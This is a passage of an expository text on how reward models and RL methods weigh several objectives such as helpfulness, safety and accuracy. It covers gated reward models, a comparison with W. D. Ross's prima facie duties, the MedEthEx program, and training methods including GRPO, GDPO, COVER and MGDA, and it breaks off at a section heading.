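A gate is also limited by its heads, because giving a head more weight will not help if its scores do not distinguish between two answers. *RM-Bench* (2024) examined the separate correctness and verbosity scores of Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter model. Correct answers, whether short or long, clearly scored higher for correctness only on safety prompts. In mathematics and code, the correctness scores of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

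### Selecting rules and experts

Li and colleagues describe a 2025 safety reward model in which a second network picks the rules relevant to each input. For example, the rule against stereotyping people by race, gender or sexual orientation matters for a joke about a nationality but not for a question about fireworks.

Li and colleagues themselves went back to fixed weights. They object that networks like ArmoRM's gate need extra training data and hide the relative importance of the rules, and that learned weights often transfer poorly to new datasets. Their alternative uses the entropy $H_k$ of each rule's ratings, which is zero when all answers get the same rating and highest when the ratings are spread evenly:

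$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}$$

The constant $\tau$ is 2 by default. A language model rated about 70,000 pairs of answers on ten safety rules, and a rule's entropy had a correlation of −0.93 with its accuracy in picking the answer people preferred. On RewardBench's safety tasks, the method did better than equal weights and a single Bradley-Terry head. These weights are easier to inspect than a gate's, but they too measure reliability rather than importance. A rule that almost every answer satisfies gets more than twice the weight of one whose ratings are spread evenly over five grades, whatever the two rules are about.

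*Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025) extends direct preference optimization to several expert policies, with a gate that weights them by prompt. Its model of preferences assumes that one of several reward functions governs each comparison, and the gate gives the probability of each. The chance that a rater prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ is then

$$\sum_k w_k(x)\,\sigma\big(r_k(x,a) - r_k(x,b)\big)$$

ArmoRM averages the scores and then computes one probability, whereas this formula averages the probabilities, which can reverse a ranking. Suppose $a$ leads by 10 points on a reward with weight 0.3 and trails by 2 points on a reward with weight 0.7. The weighted lead is 1.6 points, so averaging the scores gives $a$ an 83 percent chance of being preferred. Averaging the probabilities gives it 38 percent, because a lead on one reward, however large, can add no more than that reward's weight.

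Some gates choose between experts that don't stand for principles. In *UMM-RM* (2025), the experts start as identical copies of a layer inside the reward model, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. One shared expert keeps a fixed share of the weight whatever the prompt. Nothing in the training assigns honesty to a particular expert, so a developer could not say which one handles it.

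*Evolutionary Soups* (2026) moves the gate into the language model that writes the answers. The gate sets new weights at every layer for a group of expert models. It replaces the softmax with entmax, which can give weights of exactly 0 or 1. For raw outputs of 2 and 0.5, a softmax gives weights of 0.82 and 0.18, while one common version of entmax gives 1 and 0. The gate can therefore exclude an irrelevant expert completely, but an error in how the gate reads the context can also exclude a relevant one.

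### When varying the weights is inefficient

Suppose a policy answers two prompts, A and B, and a judge scores each possible answer for helpfulness and safety. The gate gives safety a weight of 0.9 on prompt A and 0.1 on prompt B.

| Prompt | Answer | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|
| A, safety weight 0.9 | (6, 5) | 5.1 |
| A, safety weight 0.9 | (2, 6) | 5.6 |
| B, safety weight 0.1 | (5, 6) | 5.1 |
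| B, safety weight 0.1 | (6, 2) | 5.6 |

The gated totals are highest for (2, 6) on prompt A and (6, 2) on prompt B, which average (4, 4). The rejected answers, (6, 5) and (5, 6), average (5.5, 5.5). The gated policy is therefore worse on both scores, even though it picks the best answer under each prompt's weights. Any fixed safety weight between 0.2 and 0.8 would have selected the better pair.

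The loss comes from trading helpfulness against safety at different rates on different prompts. On prompt A, the policy gives up four points of helpfulness for one point of safety, and on prompt B it gives up four points of safety for one point of helpfulness. Reversing both choices would raise total helpfulness and total safety by three points each.

The argument assumes that a point of safety is worth the same on both prompts. Suppose prompt A asks about mixing cleaning products and prompt B asks for a limerick. On prompt A, one point of safety separates a vague warning from a clear one. On prompt B, four points separate a clean joke from a mildly rude one. If a point of safety is worth nine points of helpfulness on prompt A and a ninth of a point on prompt B, the gate's two answers are worth a total of 62.2 points of helpfulness and the alternatives 56.7, so the gate's choices are now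 better. A fixed sum with equal weights would make the same choices if the safety scores already reflected these differences in value.

A gate can also be justified if a score is less accurate on some prompts. A safety head might mistake a chemistry exercise for a request to make a weapon, and a low weight on safety would then reduce the effect of the error. In that case, the averages in the example would be misleading, because the safety score of 2 would be wrong.

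ArmoRM's only dedicated safety head was trained on labels that mark an answer as safe or unsafe, so an insult and a working recipe for poison both count as 0. The gating network could compensate by giving safety more weight when a prompt is about poison. But it is trained only to match the preference data, so its weights will reflect how serious the harm could be only as far as the raters' choices did.

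## Gating compared with the weighing of prima facie duties

A gate that gives safety more weight on questions about poison resembles a person deciding which duty matters more in a particular situation. The philosopher W. D. Ross gave the best-known account of such decisions in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He argued that people have several basic duties, that these can conflict, and that no formula settles which one prevails.

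### Ross's account

Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, and on the way you could prevent a serious accident. Ross thinks you should break the promise, because your duty to relieve distress is here "more of a duty" than your duty to keep promises. His main opponent, G. E. Moore, would have agreed, but because he held that the right act is always the one that produces the most good. To show where the theories differ, Ross imagines that keeping a promise would give one person 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would give someone else 1,001, with all other effects equal. Moore's theory requires breaking the promise, but Ross thinks only a much larger difference could justify that.

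Ross calls these duties *prima facie* duties. An act is a prima facie duty if it has some feature, such as keeping a promise, that would make it a duty if nothing else about it mattered morally. Whether it is an actual duty, the thing one ought to do, depends on all its morally significant features together. Ross means a real fact about the act, and he apologizes for the Latin because it suggests a first impression that may turn out to be false. He compares a prima facie duty to the pull of gravity between two bodies, which is real even though how a body moves depends on all the forces acting on it.

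Ross's provisional list has seven kinds of prima facie duty: fidelity (keeping promises), reparation (making up for wrongs one has done), gratitude, justice (matching happiness to merit), beneficence, self-improvement and non-maleficence (not injuring others). Fidelity includes honesty, because entering a conversation implies a promise not to lie. Ross then places justice and self-improvement under a general duty to produce good, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) counts five basic duties.

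These duties have no fixed order. Ross thinks that not injuring people generally matters more than benefiting them, and that promises, reparation and gratitude are especially binding, but he finds no general rules for comparing duties. The right act has the "greatest balance" of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness, and finding it takes judgment. He believes we know the duties with certainty, as we know the axioms of arithmetic, but that a verdict on a particular case is only a probable opinion. He compares reaching such a verdict to judging a poem, which can be beautiful in some respects and not in others, though nobody deduces from these how beautiful it is overall.

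The political philosopher John Rawls called this kind of view "half a conception", because rational discussion ends once two people weigh the duties differently. Ross had already answered a similar objection by pointing out that Moore's theory, which includes several kinds of good, such as knowledge and pleasure, also offers no way to prove which of two goods is greater.

An overridden duty also leaves what later philosophers call a *residue*. Someone who rightly breaks a promise still has a prima facie duty to keep it. Ross says they will feel compunction, though not shame, and have a duty to make it up somehow to the person they made the promise to.

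### Matching the parts

| Ross's account | A gated reward model such as ArmoRM |
|---|---|
| The situation | The prompt, including earlier turns of the conversation |
| Prima facie duties | The scores for each attribute |
| How binding each duty is in the situation | The weights |
| Judgment of the case | The trained gate |
| The act with the greatest balance of rightness | The answer with the highest total |

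Some of Ross's duties have close counterparts among the usual principles for assistants. Beneficence corresponds to helpfulness, non-maleficence to harmlessness, and part of fidelity to honesty. Ross's theory and a gate are most alike in that neither ranks the principles once and for all, which is also what distinguishes a gate from a sum with fixed weights.

Ross's view also offers a defense of varying the weights. A gate can lower the average score on every principle, as the example with two prompts showed. If the scores measured good, a follower of Moore would count that as a loss. Ross would not have to, because he thinks what we owe to one person isn't just a contribution to a total.

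The comparison is weaker in that a gate sets the weights from the prompt alone. Ross judges particular acts, and how much a duty matters can depend on how badly an act would violate it. Suppose someone asks how to stop a neighbor's dog from barking. One answer includes a cruel insult about the neighbor and another recommends poisoning the dog. The gate has to give safety the same weight for both. A safety score that measured severity would still separate them, but ArmoRM's doesn't measure it.

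A gate also always combines scores by adding them. Ross's talk of a balance and his analogy with forces suggest that he sometimes thought of duties this way too. A sum can even handle his example of the promise. If keeping it counts for 100 units of good, it outweighs a gain of one unit but not a gain of 500. His remark about poems suggests otherwise, and some verdicts seem to require more than addition. In the friendly but false answer about ginger tea and strep throat, the warmth makes the falsehood more persuasive, so a careful judge might give it no credit for warmth, while still preferring a warm true answer to a cold one. With a gate, one more point of warmth raises the total by the same amount whether the answer is true or false.

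The total also leaves no moral residue when one principle outweighs another. Suppose a person asks for the dose of a dangerous medicine, and safety outweighs helpfulness, so training favors a refusal. The reward vector still contains the refusal's low helpfulness score, but the policy learns only from the total. A person who felt Ross's compunction might apologize and suggest calling a pharmacist. A reward model can favor answers that do this, and a developer could add a head that scores attempts to make amends. Because the gate reads earlier turns, it could learn to raise that head's weight after the assistant had broken a promise. This might produce the right behavior, but someone would have to design it, whereas in Ross's account the residue follows from the duty itself.

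The weights also come from raters' choices, while Ross's judgments depend on reasons, as when a person breaks the promise because someone is about to be hurt. No such reason explains the large weight that ArmoRM's gate gave to code complexity in the example about synonyms. Ross also starts from verdicts, since he writes that the moral convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people are the data of ethics, as sense perceptions are the data of science. But he expects the philosopher to compare those convictions and reject any that conflict with others that hold up better on reflection. The gate is trained to fit the raters' choices without this step.

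### Considerations that change sign

Jonathan Dancy, the leading defender of *moral particularism*, thinks Ross kept too much of the idea that morality follows principles. Ross assumes that keeping a promise always counts in an act's favor, even when something else outweighs it. Dancy holds that a consideration can favor an act in one case, count against it in another and be irrelevant in a third. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark. Its humor is usually a reason to make it, and may be a stronger reason if the remark would break an unduly somber mood. But if the remark would also be offensive, its humor may be no reason to make it, or even a reason not to.

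A gate with positive weights can make a consideration stronger or weaker, but it can't reverse it. This fits Ross's view but not Dancy's. ArmoRM's length correction is a partial exception, because it subtracts the verbosity score times a factor that depends on the prompt. Verbosity will still nearly always count against an answer, and could count in its favor only if the gate put enough weight on scores that tend to fall as verbosity rises.

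A developer could replace the softmax with a function that allows negative weights, but not every principle seems to need them. *Particularism and Moral Theory* (Cullity and Holton, 2002) discusses a weaker particularism on which only some considerations can count for an act in one case and against it in another. *Ethics without reasons?* (Crisp, 2007) gives a plausible example of a consideration that never changes, which is that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an act. A gate built on this view could allow either sign for humor or length but only positive weights for harmlessness. If every score could take either sign, the gate could learn a negative weight for honesty on prompts where raters preferred flattery.

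Negative weights still wouldn't handle the warm falsehood, because the sign would have to differ between two answers to the same prompt. Dancy's critics instead build the context into the reason. If the reason is that a remark is funny *and inoffensive*, it may always count in the remark's favor. A developer could likewise train a head on "appropriate humor". Its score would have to reflect how much offense a joke can give before it stops being appropriate, so part of the trade-off would move from the gate into that score.

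### Learning the weighing from ethicists

Researchers tried to compute Ross-style judgments long before language models had reward heads. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) accepted that there are several prima facie duties but objected to Ross's reliance on intuition because it lets people rationalize whatever they feel like doing. Their program, MedEthEx, learns a rule from cases on which ethicists agree.

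The program by Anderson and colleagues covers one medical dilemma, in which a competent adult refuses a recommended treatment and a health worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. An ethicist scores both actions from −2 to 2 on three duties: non-maleficence, beneficence and respect for the patient's autonomy, in that order. Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four cases.

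| What the patient refuses, and why | Try again | Accept | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic that would probably save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs | (2, 2, −1) | (−2, −2, 2) | Accept |
| Medicine that only eases a virus's symptoms, because of a false rumor | (0, 1, −1) | (0, −1, 1) | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months, because he wrongly believes he has no cancer | (1, 1, −1) | (−1, −1, 1) | Try again |
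| Simple surgery on a disfiguring growth, because of depression | (0, 2, −1) | (0, −2, 1) | Try again |

The program subtracts one action's scores from the other's. It then uses inductive logic programming to search for logical conditions that fit every correct verdict and no reversed one. Under one condition it found, an action is preferable if it is at least one point better on non-maleficence and at most two points worse on autonomy, whatever its score for beneficence. Trying again meets this condition in the chemotherapy case, where it is two points better on non-maleficence and two points worse on autonomy, but not in the antibiotic case, where it is three points worse on autonomy.

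The complete rule is to challenge a refusal only if the decision isn't fully autonomous and accepting the refusal would cause some harm or a severe loss of benefit. This rule covers all 18 cases possible in the dilemma. It is consistent with Ross's view that harm matters more than an equal loss of benefit, since a moderate harm is enough to justify a challenge but a moderate loss of benefit is not.

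Anderson and colleagues say that linear weights are not expressive enough for such relationships. Their own cases bear this out for fixed weights. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the weights on the three duties, the antibiotic and chemotherapy verdicts require

$$3c > 4(a+b) \quad\text{and}\quad a+b > c$$

No single set of non-negative weights satisfies both. A gate could satisfy both by giving autonomy more weight when the patient's decision is fully autonomous. Changing the scale would also work. If accepting a fully autonomous decision scored 8 for autonomy instead of 2, fixed weights of 5, 3 and 4 would reproduce the learned rule in all 18 cases. The conflict comes from how the scale measures autonomy, so it doesn't show that these duties can't be added.

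MedEthEx has a big advantage over a gate: a doctor can read its rule and dispute it. But people have to supply the scores, the rule covers only one narrow dilemma, and the verdicts it was learned from came from a published book and the team's own ethicist. The program also returns only the preferable action, so it represents moral residue no better than a gate does.

Anderson and Anderson later built GenEth, which develops principles for other domains through a dialogue with ethicists. In an "Ethical Turing Test", which compares the system's judgments with those of ethicists, the two agreed on 123 of 140 questions, or about 88 percent. This agreement supports the system's judgments but not the claim that they rest on several duties. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* disputes that claim and argues that a properly programmed agent may eventually need only one duty, to produce a satisfactory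 amount of expected welfare.

### Whether good verdicts are enough

A developer could reply to most of these objections that a reward model isn't a moral theory and only has to rank answers as a good judge would, by whatever method. This reply draws support from the distinction between standards, which explain why an act is right, and guides, which help people choose, because a gate only needs to be a guide. Some particularists also compare moral knowledge to perception or a skill. On their view, a wise person can recognize the right act without applying a principle, so the lack of a readable rule isn't a defect in itself.

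The reply works only if the gate's verdicts stay good on prompts unlike its training data. A risk of death is a reason for caution in any conversation, but a correlation between code complexity and good lists of synonyms may disappear in a new setting. The reply also doesn't apply to verdicts that the gate's structure rules out, such as giving credit for warmth only when an answer is true. Finally, it needs a standard for which verdicts are good. MedEthEx learned from cases on which ethicists agreed, whereas a gate learns from whatever its raters preferred.

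If only verdicts matter, there is also less reason to keep the scores separate. A single preference model would be the better choice if it predicted good verdicts more accurately, and the newer Skywork model, which has no gate, ranks answers more accurately than ArmoRM. The remaining argument for a gate is that people can inspect its weights and object to them. This requires weights that express priorities someone could defend, and training a gate to predict raters' choices doesn't ensure that.

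## Training one model on several rewards at once

Inspecting the reward weights is useful only if training applies them. A developer can give accuracy and conciseness a weight of 0.5 each and still get a policy whose answers become shorter and less accurate, because each reward's influence also depends on how much its scores vary between answers and whether they correlate with the other rewards' scores.

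### What summing first removes

Many developers train on several rewards with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, credit with powering DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers. GRPO adds up the rewards of answer $i$ to get a total $R_i$, then compares that total with the rest of the group:

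$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

The number $A_i$ is the answer's *advantage*. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable, and advantages further from zero produce larger changes.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example to show what is lost when rewards are added together before they are normalized. Suppose the policy writes two answers and there are two yes-or-no rewards, one for correctness and one for format. If the first answer earns neither reward and the second earns one, the totals are 0 and 1 and the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the second answer earns both rewards, the totals are 0 and 2, but the advantages are the same because the standard deviation doubles along with the gap between the totals. The training signal is therefore the same whether the second answer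 earns one reward or both.

Like any method that trains on a single total, GRPO also treats answers with equal totals alike, as *BalCapRL* (2026) notes, so the curt, true answer about ginger tea is treated the same as the friendly, false one.

A reward's scale also affects how much it influences the total. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, the correctness reward runs from −3 to 3 and the format reward is 0 or 1, so with equal weights correctness can change the total by six times as much. *Decomposer* (2026) points out that a reward with a high variance can dominate the total even when the developer meant several rewards to matter.

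A reward that varies much more than the others dominates the divisor GRPO uses to normalize the total reward. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one of three rewards accounts for 91 percent of the total's variance. All the answers to a prompt share one divisor, so this doesn't change the rewards' relative weights on that prompt, but it does affect how much the prompt counts in training. CorrGRPO computes the divisor from the correlations between rewards, so a reward's scale no longer affects it. On four coding benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with CorrGRPO had an average pass rate of 51.5 percent, compared with 47.3 percent with GRPO.

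### Normalizing each reward first

GDPO, which Liu and colleagues developed at Nvidia, normalizes each reward within the group before adding them up:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

It then rescales the results across the whole training batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. Before this rescaling, an answer in the two-answer example now gets an advantage of 0.71 for winning on one reward and 1.41 for winning on both.

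GDPO doesn't always give different advantages to answers that get the same advantage under GRPO. Suppose each of three answers in a group earns exactly one of the two rewards. With equal weights, GDPO gives all three an advantage of zero, because each answer's two normalized rewards are equal and opposite. Liu and colleagues mention this case but expect the advantages to be non-zero. Answers with the same weighted total get different advantages only if the rewards have different standard deviations in the group.

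In the tool-calling experiment, a small Qwen model learned to call software tools in a prescribed format. Over five runs, its average accuracy was 32.8 percent with GDPO and 30.2 percent with GRPO, and its format was correct 80.7 percent of the time with GDPO and 76.3 percent with GRPO. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation also restores the difference between earning one reward and earning two, but the model trained that way never got the format right.

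Liu and colleagues also trained three models to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens. On AIME, a set of competition problems, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO for every model, with the largest gap for the smallest model (29.4 against 23.1 percent). All three models were less accurate on AIME after training than before, some slightly and some clearly, so GDPO's benefit there was a smaller loss of accuracy from shortening the answers. On the other four benchmarks, the two methods were within a point of each other for the two larger models. In Hu and colleagues' coding tests, GDPO and GRPO were practically level for models of up to 3 billion parameters, and GDPO was 1.6 points ahead at 7 billion.

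Dividing by each reward's standard deviation also reweights the rewards. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* that, under idealized conditions, GDPO gives reward $k$ an effective weight of $w_k/\sigma_k(x)$, where $\sigma_k(x)$ is the reward's standard deviation on prompt $x$. Suppose four answers score 0.70, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.73 for honesty on one prompt, and 0.10, 0.40, 0.70 and 1.00 on another. GDPO converts both lists to −1.16, −0.39, 0.39 and 1.16, so the same difference in honesty scores counts thirty times as much on the first prompt. If the small differences on that prompt are only noise from the judge, GDPO amplifies the noise. The reweighting is slight for yes-or-no rewards, whose standard deviations in a group of four are either zero or between 0.50 and 0.58.

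Even if a developer specifies fixed weights, training with GDPO therefore applies weights that vary by prompt. A gate also varies the weights by prompt, but in GDPO the spread of the scores determines them. The earlier argument that varying the weights can lower the average score on every principle applies here too.

Even after normalization, changing a reward's weight may have little effect. Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on the length limit from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and then 0.25. The share of AIME answers over the limit changed by at most 1.3 percentage points between weights of 1 and 0.5 with either method, and it rose clearly only at 0.25. Keeping an answer short is much easier than solving the problem, so the policy learned to stay under the limit almost regardless of the weight.

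Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better, and no fixed weights can reproduce this rule. With GDPO, it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2 to 12.3 percent. Under this rule, more answers also exceeded the limit each time the length weight was lowered, as expected.

### The covariance law

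In the mathematics experiment by Yuan and colleagues, the total reward rose while correctness collapsed. Lu and Jiang call this pattern *cross-objective interference* and derive a condition for it. Consider an ideal training step that multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{\eta s}$, where $s$ is the answer's combined score and $\eta$ is a small step size, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. For a single prompt, the average of reward $r_m$ changes by

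$$\Delta_m = \eta\,\text{Cov}(r_m, s) + O(\eta^2)$$

and for a set of prompts, the covariance is averaged over them. The covariance is positive if answers with a high combined score also tend to score highly on objective $m$. To first order, then, an objective improves only if its score covaries positively with the combined score, and it gets worse if the covariance is negative. The combined score itself always improves unless it is constant, since its covariance with itself is its variance.

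For a weighted sum, the covariance splits into one term per reward:

$$\text{Cov}(r_m, s) = \sum_j w_j\,\text{Cov}(r_m, r_j)$$

Suppose the accuracy and conciseness rewards each have a weight of 0.5. Among the policy's current answers, the accuracy reward has a variance of 1 and the conciseness reward has a variance of 4. Their covariance is −1.5 because longer answers tend to be correct.

| | Covariance with the total | Effect of a small step |
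|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1.5) = −0.25 | Falls |
| Conciseness | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−1.5) = 1.25 | Rises |

Both rewards would rise if accuracy had a weight between 0.60 and about 0.73. Dividing each reward by its standard deviation, as GDPO does, has the same effect as giving accuracy a weight of two thirds and the other reward one third, so it would prevent the fall in this case. With two equally weighted rewards, normalization always prevents such a fall unless the rewards are perfectly opposed. With three rewards, it may not. If accuracy has a correlation of −0.6 with both conciseness and clarity, its correlations with all three rewards, including itself, add up to 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2, so training on the combined reward can still lower accuracy.

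Training can be working as intended even when accuracy falls. If the developer values a point of conciseness as much as a point of accuracy, the step in the table is an improvement. It is a mistake if the reward weights didn't reflect what the developer wanted, or if it leads to a worse policy in the long run. The covariances depend on the answers the policy currently writes, so an objective can rise early in training and fall later even if the reward weights stay the same.

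Positive correlation between rewards also makes weights harder to interpret. Suppose that, after normalization, accuracy has a weight of 1, length has a weight of 0.3, and their correlation is 0.8. Their covariances with the total are 1.24 and 1.10, so the total tracks length almost as closely as accuracy, even though length has less than a third of the weight. Olaleye and colleagues tried to remove this shared variation before applying the weights. They concede that this is unnecessary if a weight simply states how much a point of reward is worth. The correction can also backfire. With weights of 1 and 0.3, it makes the smaller weight negative once the correlation exceeds 0.55. In a mathematics test with two nearly identical rewards, the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training. In tool calling with three or four rewards, their method reached higher training rewards than GDPO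 but was no more accurate on new examples.

### Interference in practice

Lu and Jiang combined objectives in nine ways, including a plain weighted sum, a Lagrange multiplier and four methods that work on each objective's gradients. Of 30 runs on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, 19 showed interference, and accuracy was always the objective that suffered. Eighteen of these runs used one of two Qwen2.5 models. Similar problems appeared on other tasks with a plain weighted sum. Programs shrank from 73 to 19 tokens while the share that passed their tests fell from 56.5 to 42.4 percent, and summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4.

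Reinforcement learning can be unstable even with a single reward, so Lu and Jiang also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on accuracy alone. It finished at 0.535, compared with 0.359 when they trained it on a weighted sum of all three objectives. Most methods succeeded on the newer Qwen3-1.7B, which suggests that the objectives don't inherently conflict on these problems. Lu and Jiang offer a possible mathematical explanation for why some models get stuck in a region that favors the easy objectives. Their guarantee that training approaches the best combined score is stronger when the model already gives the best answer a high probability.

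The covariance law explains only some of the declines. In a model trained to follow formatting instructions helpfully, helpfulness fell, and its covariance with the total reward was negative on about 42 percent of prompts. But accuracy on MATH-500 also fell well below its peak, even though its covariance with the total was almost never negative. The law describes one ideal step, whereas real training takes hundreds of steps with noisy estimates, and all the prompts share the same parameters.

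Lu and Jiang's remedy, COVER, monitors these covariances and raises an objective's weight when its covariance is too low. It keeps a moving average $\bar{c}_m$ of the covariance between reward $m$ and the signal used to update the policy. When this average is below a target $c_m^*$, the weight $\lambda_m$ rises:

$$\ln \lambda_m \leftarrow \ln \lambda_m + \eta_\lambda \max(0,\; c_m^* - \bar{c}_m)$$

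The multiplier in Safe RLHF can fall again once the policy is within its limit, but COVER never lowers an objective's raw weight. An objective in COVER loses influence only when the weights of other objectives grow.

On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-1.5B, COVER raised final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435, and accuracy ended 0.101 below its peak instead of 0.149. Conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859. By the end, accuracy had 74 percent of the total weight instead of a third, so COVER had largely replaced the developer's trade-off with a different one. A target of 0.15, which accuracy's covariance normally reached, brought no improvement. At targets of 0.20 and above, the covariance never reached the target, so COVER raised accuracy's weight at every step. The gain may therefore come more from steadily increasing that weight than from responding to warning signs. COVER also did not prevent the summaries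 from collapsing. On easier mathematics problems, where the objectives improved together, no objective finished more than 0.02 below its level under the weighted sum.

### Looking for a direction that improves everything

Another family of methods, which began with the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), tries to find steps that make no objective worse. The gradient $g_k$ is the direction in parameter space that raises objective $k$ fastest. MGDA chooses non-negative weights $\alpha_k$ that add up to one and make the combined gradient as short as possible:

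$$d = \sum_k \alpha_k g_k, \quad \text{with } \alpha \text{ chosen to minimize } \|d\|^2$$

Unless $d$ is zero, a small enough step along it improves every objective. Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the gradients are (1, 0) for accuracy and (−2, 1) for conciseness. Equal weights give the direction (−0.5, 0.5), so accuracy falls at a rate of 0.5 while conciseness rises at a rate of 1.5. MGDA uses weights of 0.7 and 0.3 instead, giving the direction (0.1, 0.3), and both objectives rise at a rate of 0.1. It recalculates the weights at each step, and they usually change.

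MGDA stops when some weighted average of the gradients is zero. For example, if two objectives have gradients (1, 0) and (−2, 0), weights of two thirds and one third give zero, and no small step improves both objectives. Researchers call such a point *Pareto-stationary*. It need not be Pareto-optimal, because a better policy may exist further away.

The point where MGDA stops still reflects a trade-off. A weighted sum of the objectives, using the weights that make the gradients cancel, would also have stopped changing there, so these weights serve as the implied weights in the hyperplane argument. The user doesn't choose them. They depend on where training stops, which in turn depends on where the policy started, because a method that never lets an objective fall can only reach policies at least as good on every score. Suppose the best possible policies lie on the straight line from (10,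 0) to (0, 10), with honesty first and warmth second. A policy that starts at (6, 1) can end only between (6, 4) and (9, 1), and one that starts at (1, 6) can end only between (1, 9) and (4, 6). MGDA would not make a change that gave up one point of warmth for five of honesty, even if everyone wanted it.

Lu and Jiang mention two later methods that address parts of this. One takes a user's preferences into account. The other, GAPO, adapts gradient methods to language models but needs a separate backward pass through the network for each objective. The guarantee can also fail in practice. In Lu and Jiang's tests, MGDA had the largest fall from peak accuracy of any baseline, 0.42 on Qwen2.5-1.5B. One possible reason is that training estimates gradients from a few sampled answers, so a direction that seems to improve every objective may not improve them all.

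### Allowing one objective to get worse for a while

Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compromise*, argue that methods like MGDA stop too early. A better policy may lie on the far side of a "valley", where one objective has to fall before the others can make large gains. Their method, Pareto-lenient consensus, estimates a separate advantage for each objective at every token. If a token is bad for one objective but good for the rest, the method reduces the penalty by multiplying it by

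$$m = \frac{2}{1 + e^{S/\tau}}$$

Here $S$ is a weighted combination of the other objectives' advantages, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the penalty shrinks. The penalty applies in full when $S$ is zero and almost disappears when $S$ is large.

With two objectives, the "consensus" for each is the other objective. Suppose both have a weight of 0.5 and a token has an advantage of 0.2 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness. A weighted sum gives −0.4, so training would make the token less probable. With $\tau$ at 0.05, one of the values that worked best in Tan and colleagues' tests, the harmlessness term is multiplied by about 0.04 and the sum becomes 0.08, so training makes the token more probable. The rule is symmetrical, so a small gain in harmlessness could also outweigh a larger loss of helpfulness. But the weights no longer determine how much of one objective is traded for the other, and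 a developer who weighted them equally would probably not expect this result.

Tan and colleagues expect the leniency to fade as training converges. The gradients at their end point must still sum to zero when multiplied by the stated weights, so they are looking for a better stationary point of the weighted sum.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way averaged 7.49 for helpfulness and harmlessness from a language-model judge, compared with 7.03 for GAPO and 6.18 for rewarded soups, which average finished models. It scored higher than both on each objective. The new method's scores varied widely between answers, with a standard deviation of about 2.5. In a separate test on humor and helpfulness, the sum of the two scores was 2.72 with $\tau$ at 0.05, 1.66 at 0.5 and 2.38 at 1. This irregular pattern suggests that chance differences between training runs may be large. The results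 don't establish that the policies crossed a valley, since a different effective set of weights could also have produced higher scores.

### Removing conflicts from the training data

Some interference comes from the training examples. In *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency*, Xu, Tong and colleagues (2026) call a pair of answers *reward-consistent* if the preferred answer scores higher than the rejected one on every objective. For two existing methods that extend DPO to several objectives, they prove that adding a second objective doesn't conflict with the first if and only if the pair is reward-consistent. In HelpSteer2, 60 percent of pairs are not reward-consistent for helpfulness and harmlessness.

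To test how much this matters, Xu and colleagues trained a model to be harmless, then trained it for helpfulness on different sets of UltraFeedback pairs.

| Training pairs | Harmless answers to harmful requests | Wins for helpfulness against the original model |
|---|---|---|
| None (the harmless model) | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| All pairs | 56.5% | 72.3% |
| Only inconsistent pairs | 43.1% | 74.1% |
| Only consistent pairs | 91.0% | 43.4% |
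| Consistent pairs from newly sampled answers | 84.4% | 71.1% |

Training on consistent pairs preserved harmlessness but raised helpfulness by only 7.5 percentage points, compared with 36.4 for the full dataset. Xu and colleagues suggest there were too few such pairs. They therefore sampled eight new answers to each prompt, scored them along with the original two, and kept the consistent pair with the largest difference in helpfulness. This recovered nearly all the helpfulness gain and kept most of the harmlessness.

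The result is good evidence that a model can lose harmlessness unnecessarily. The tests measured harmlessness on harmful requests and helpfulness on ordinary ones, so a model could refuse the harmful requests and still answer the ordinary ones well. Conflicting pairs taught the model a trade-off that these prompts didn't require.

The method helps less where the principles conflict. If someone asks for the dose of a dangerous medicine, every more helpful answer may also be more harmful. No consistent pair then exists, and the policy gets no direct training on the conflict. Its behavior will depend on the model it started from and on how its training on other prompts generalizes. Xu and colleagues found that adding back a small share of inconsistent pairs, about 5 to 10 percent, could improve helpfulness with little loss of harmlessness, while more than 20 percent could do more damage. Choosing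 between the two answers in a consistent pair requires no weights, because one dominates the other. But when Xu and colleagues train for all objectives at once, they choose among the consistent pairs by the largest weighted difference in scores, so the weights still influence what the policy learns.

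## Mixing models after training

A developer can avoid interference between rewards during training by training a separate model on each reward and then combining the models. The weight given to each reward can be chosen when the combined model is used, and changed without further training. Averaging the models' parameters takes the least compute. Running all the models and combining their predictions for each token is more exact.

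### Rewarded soups

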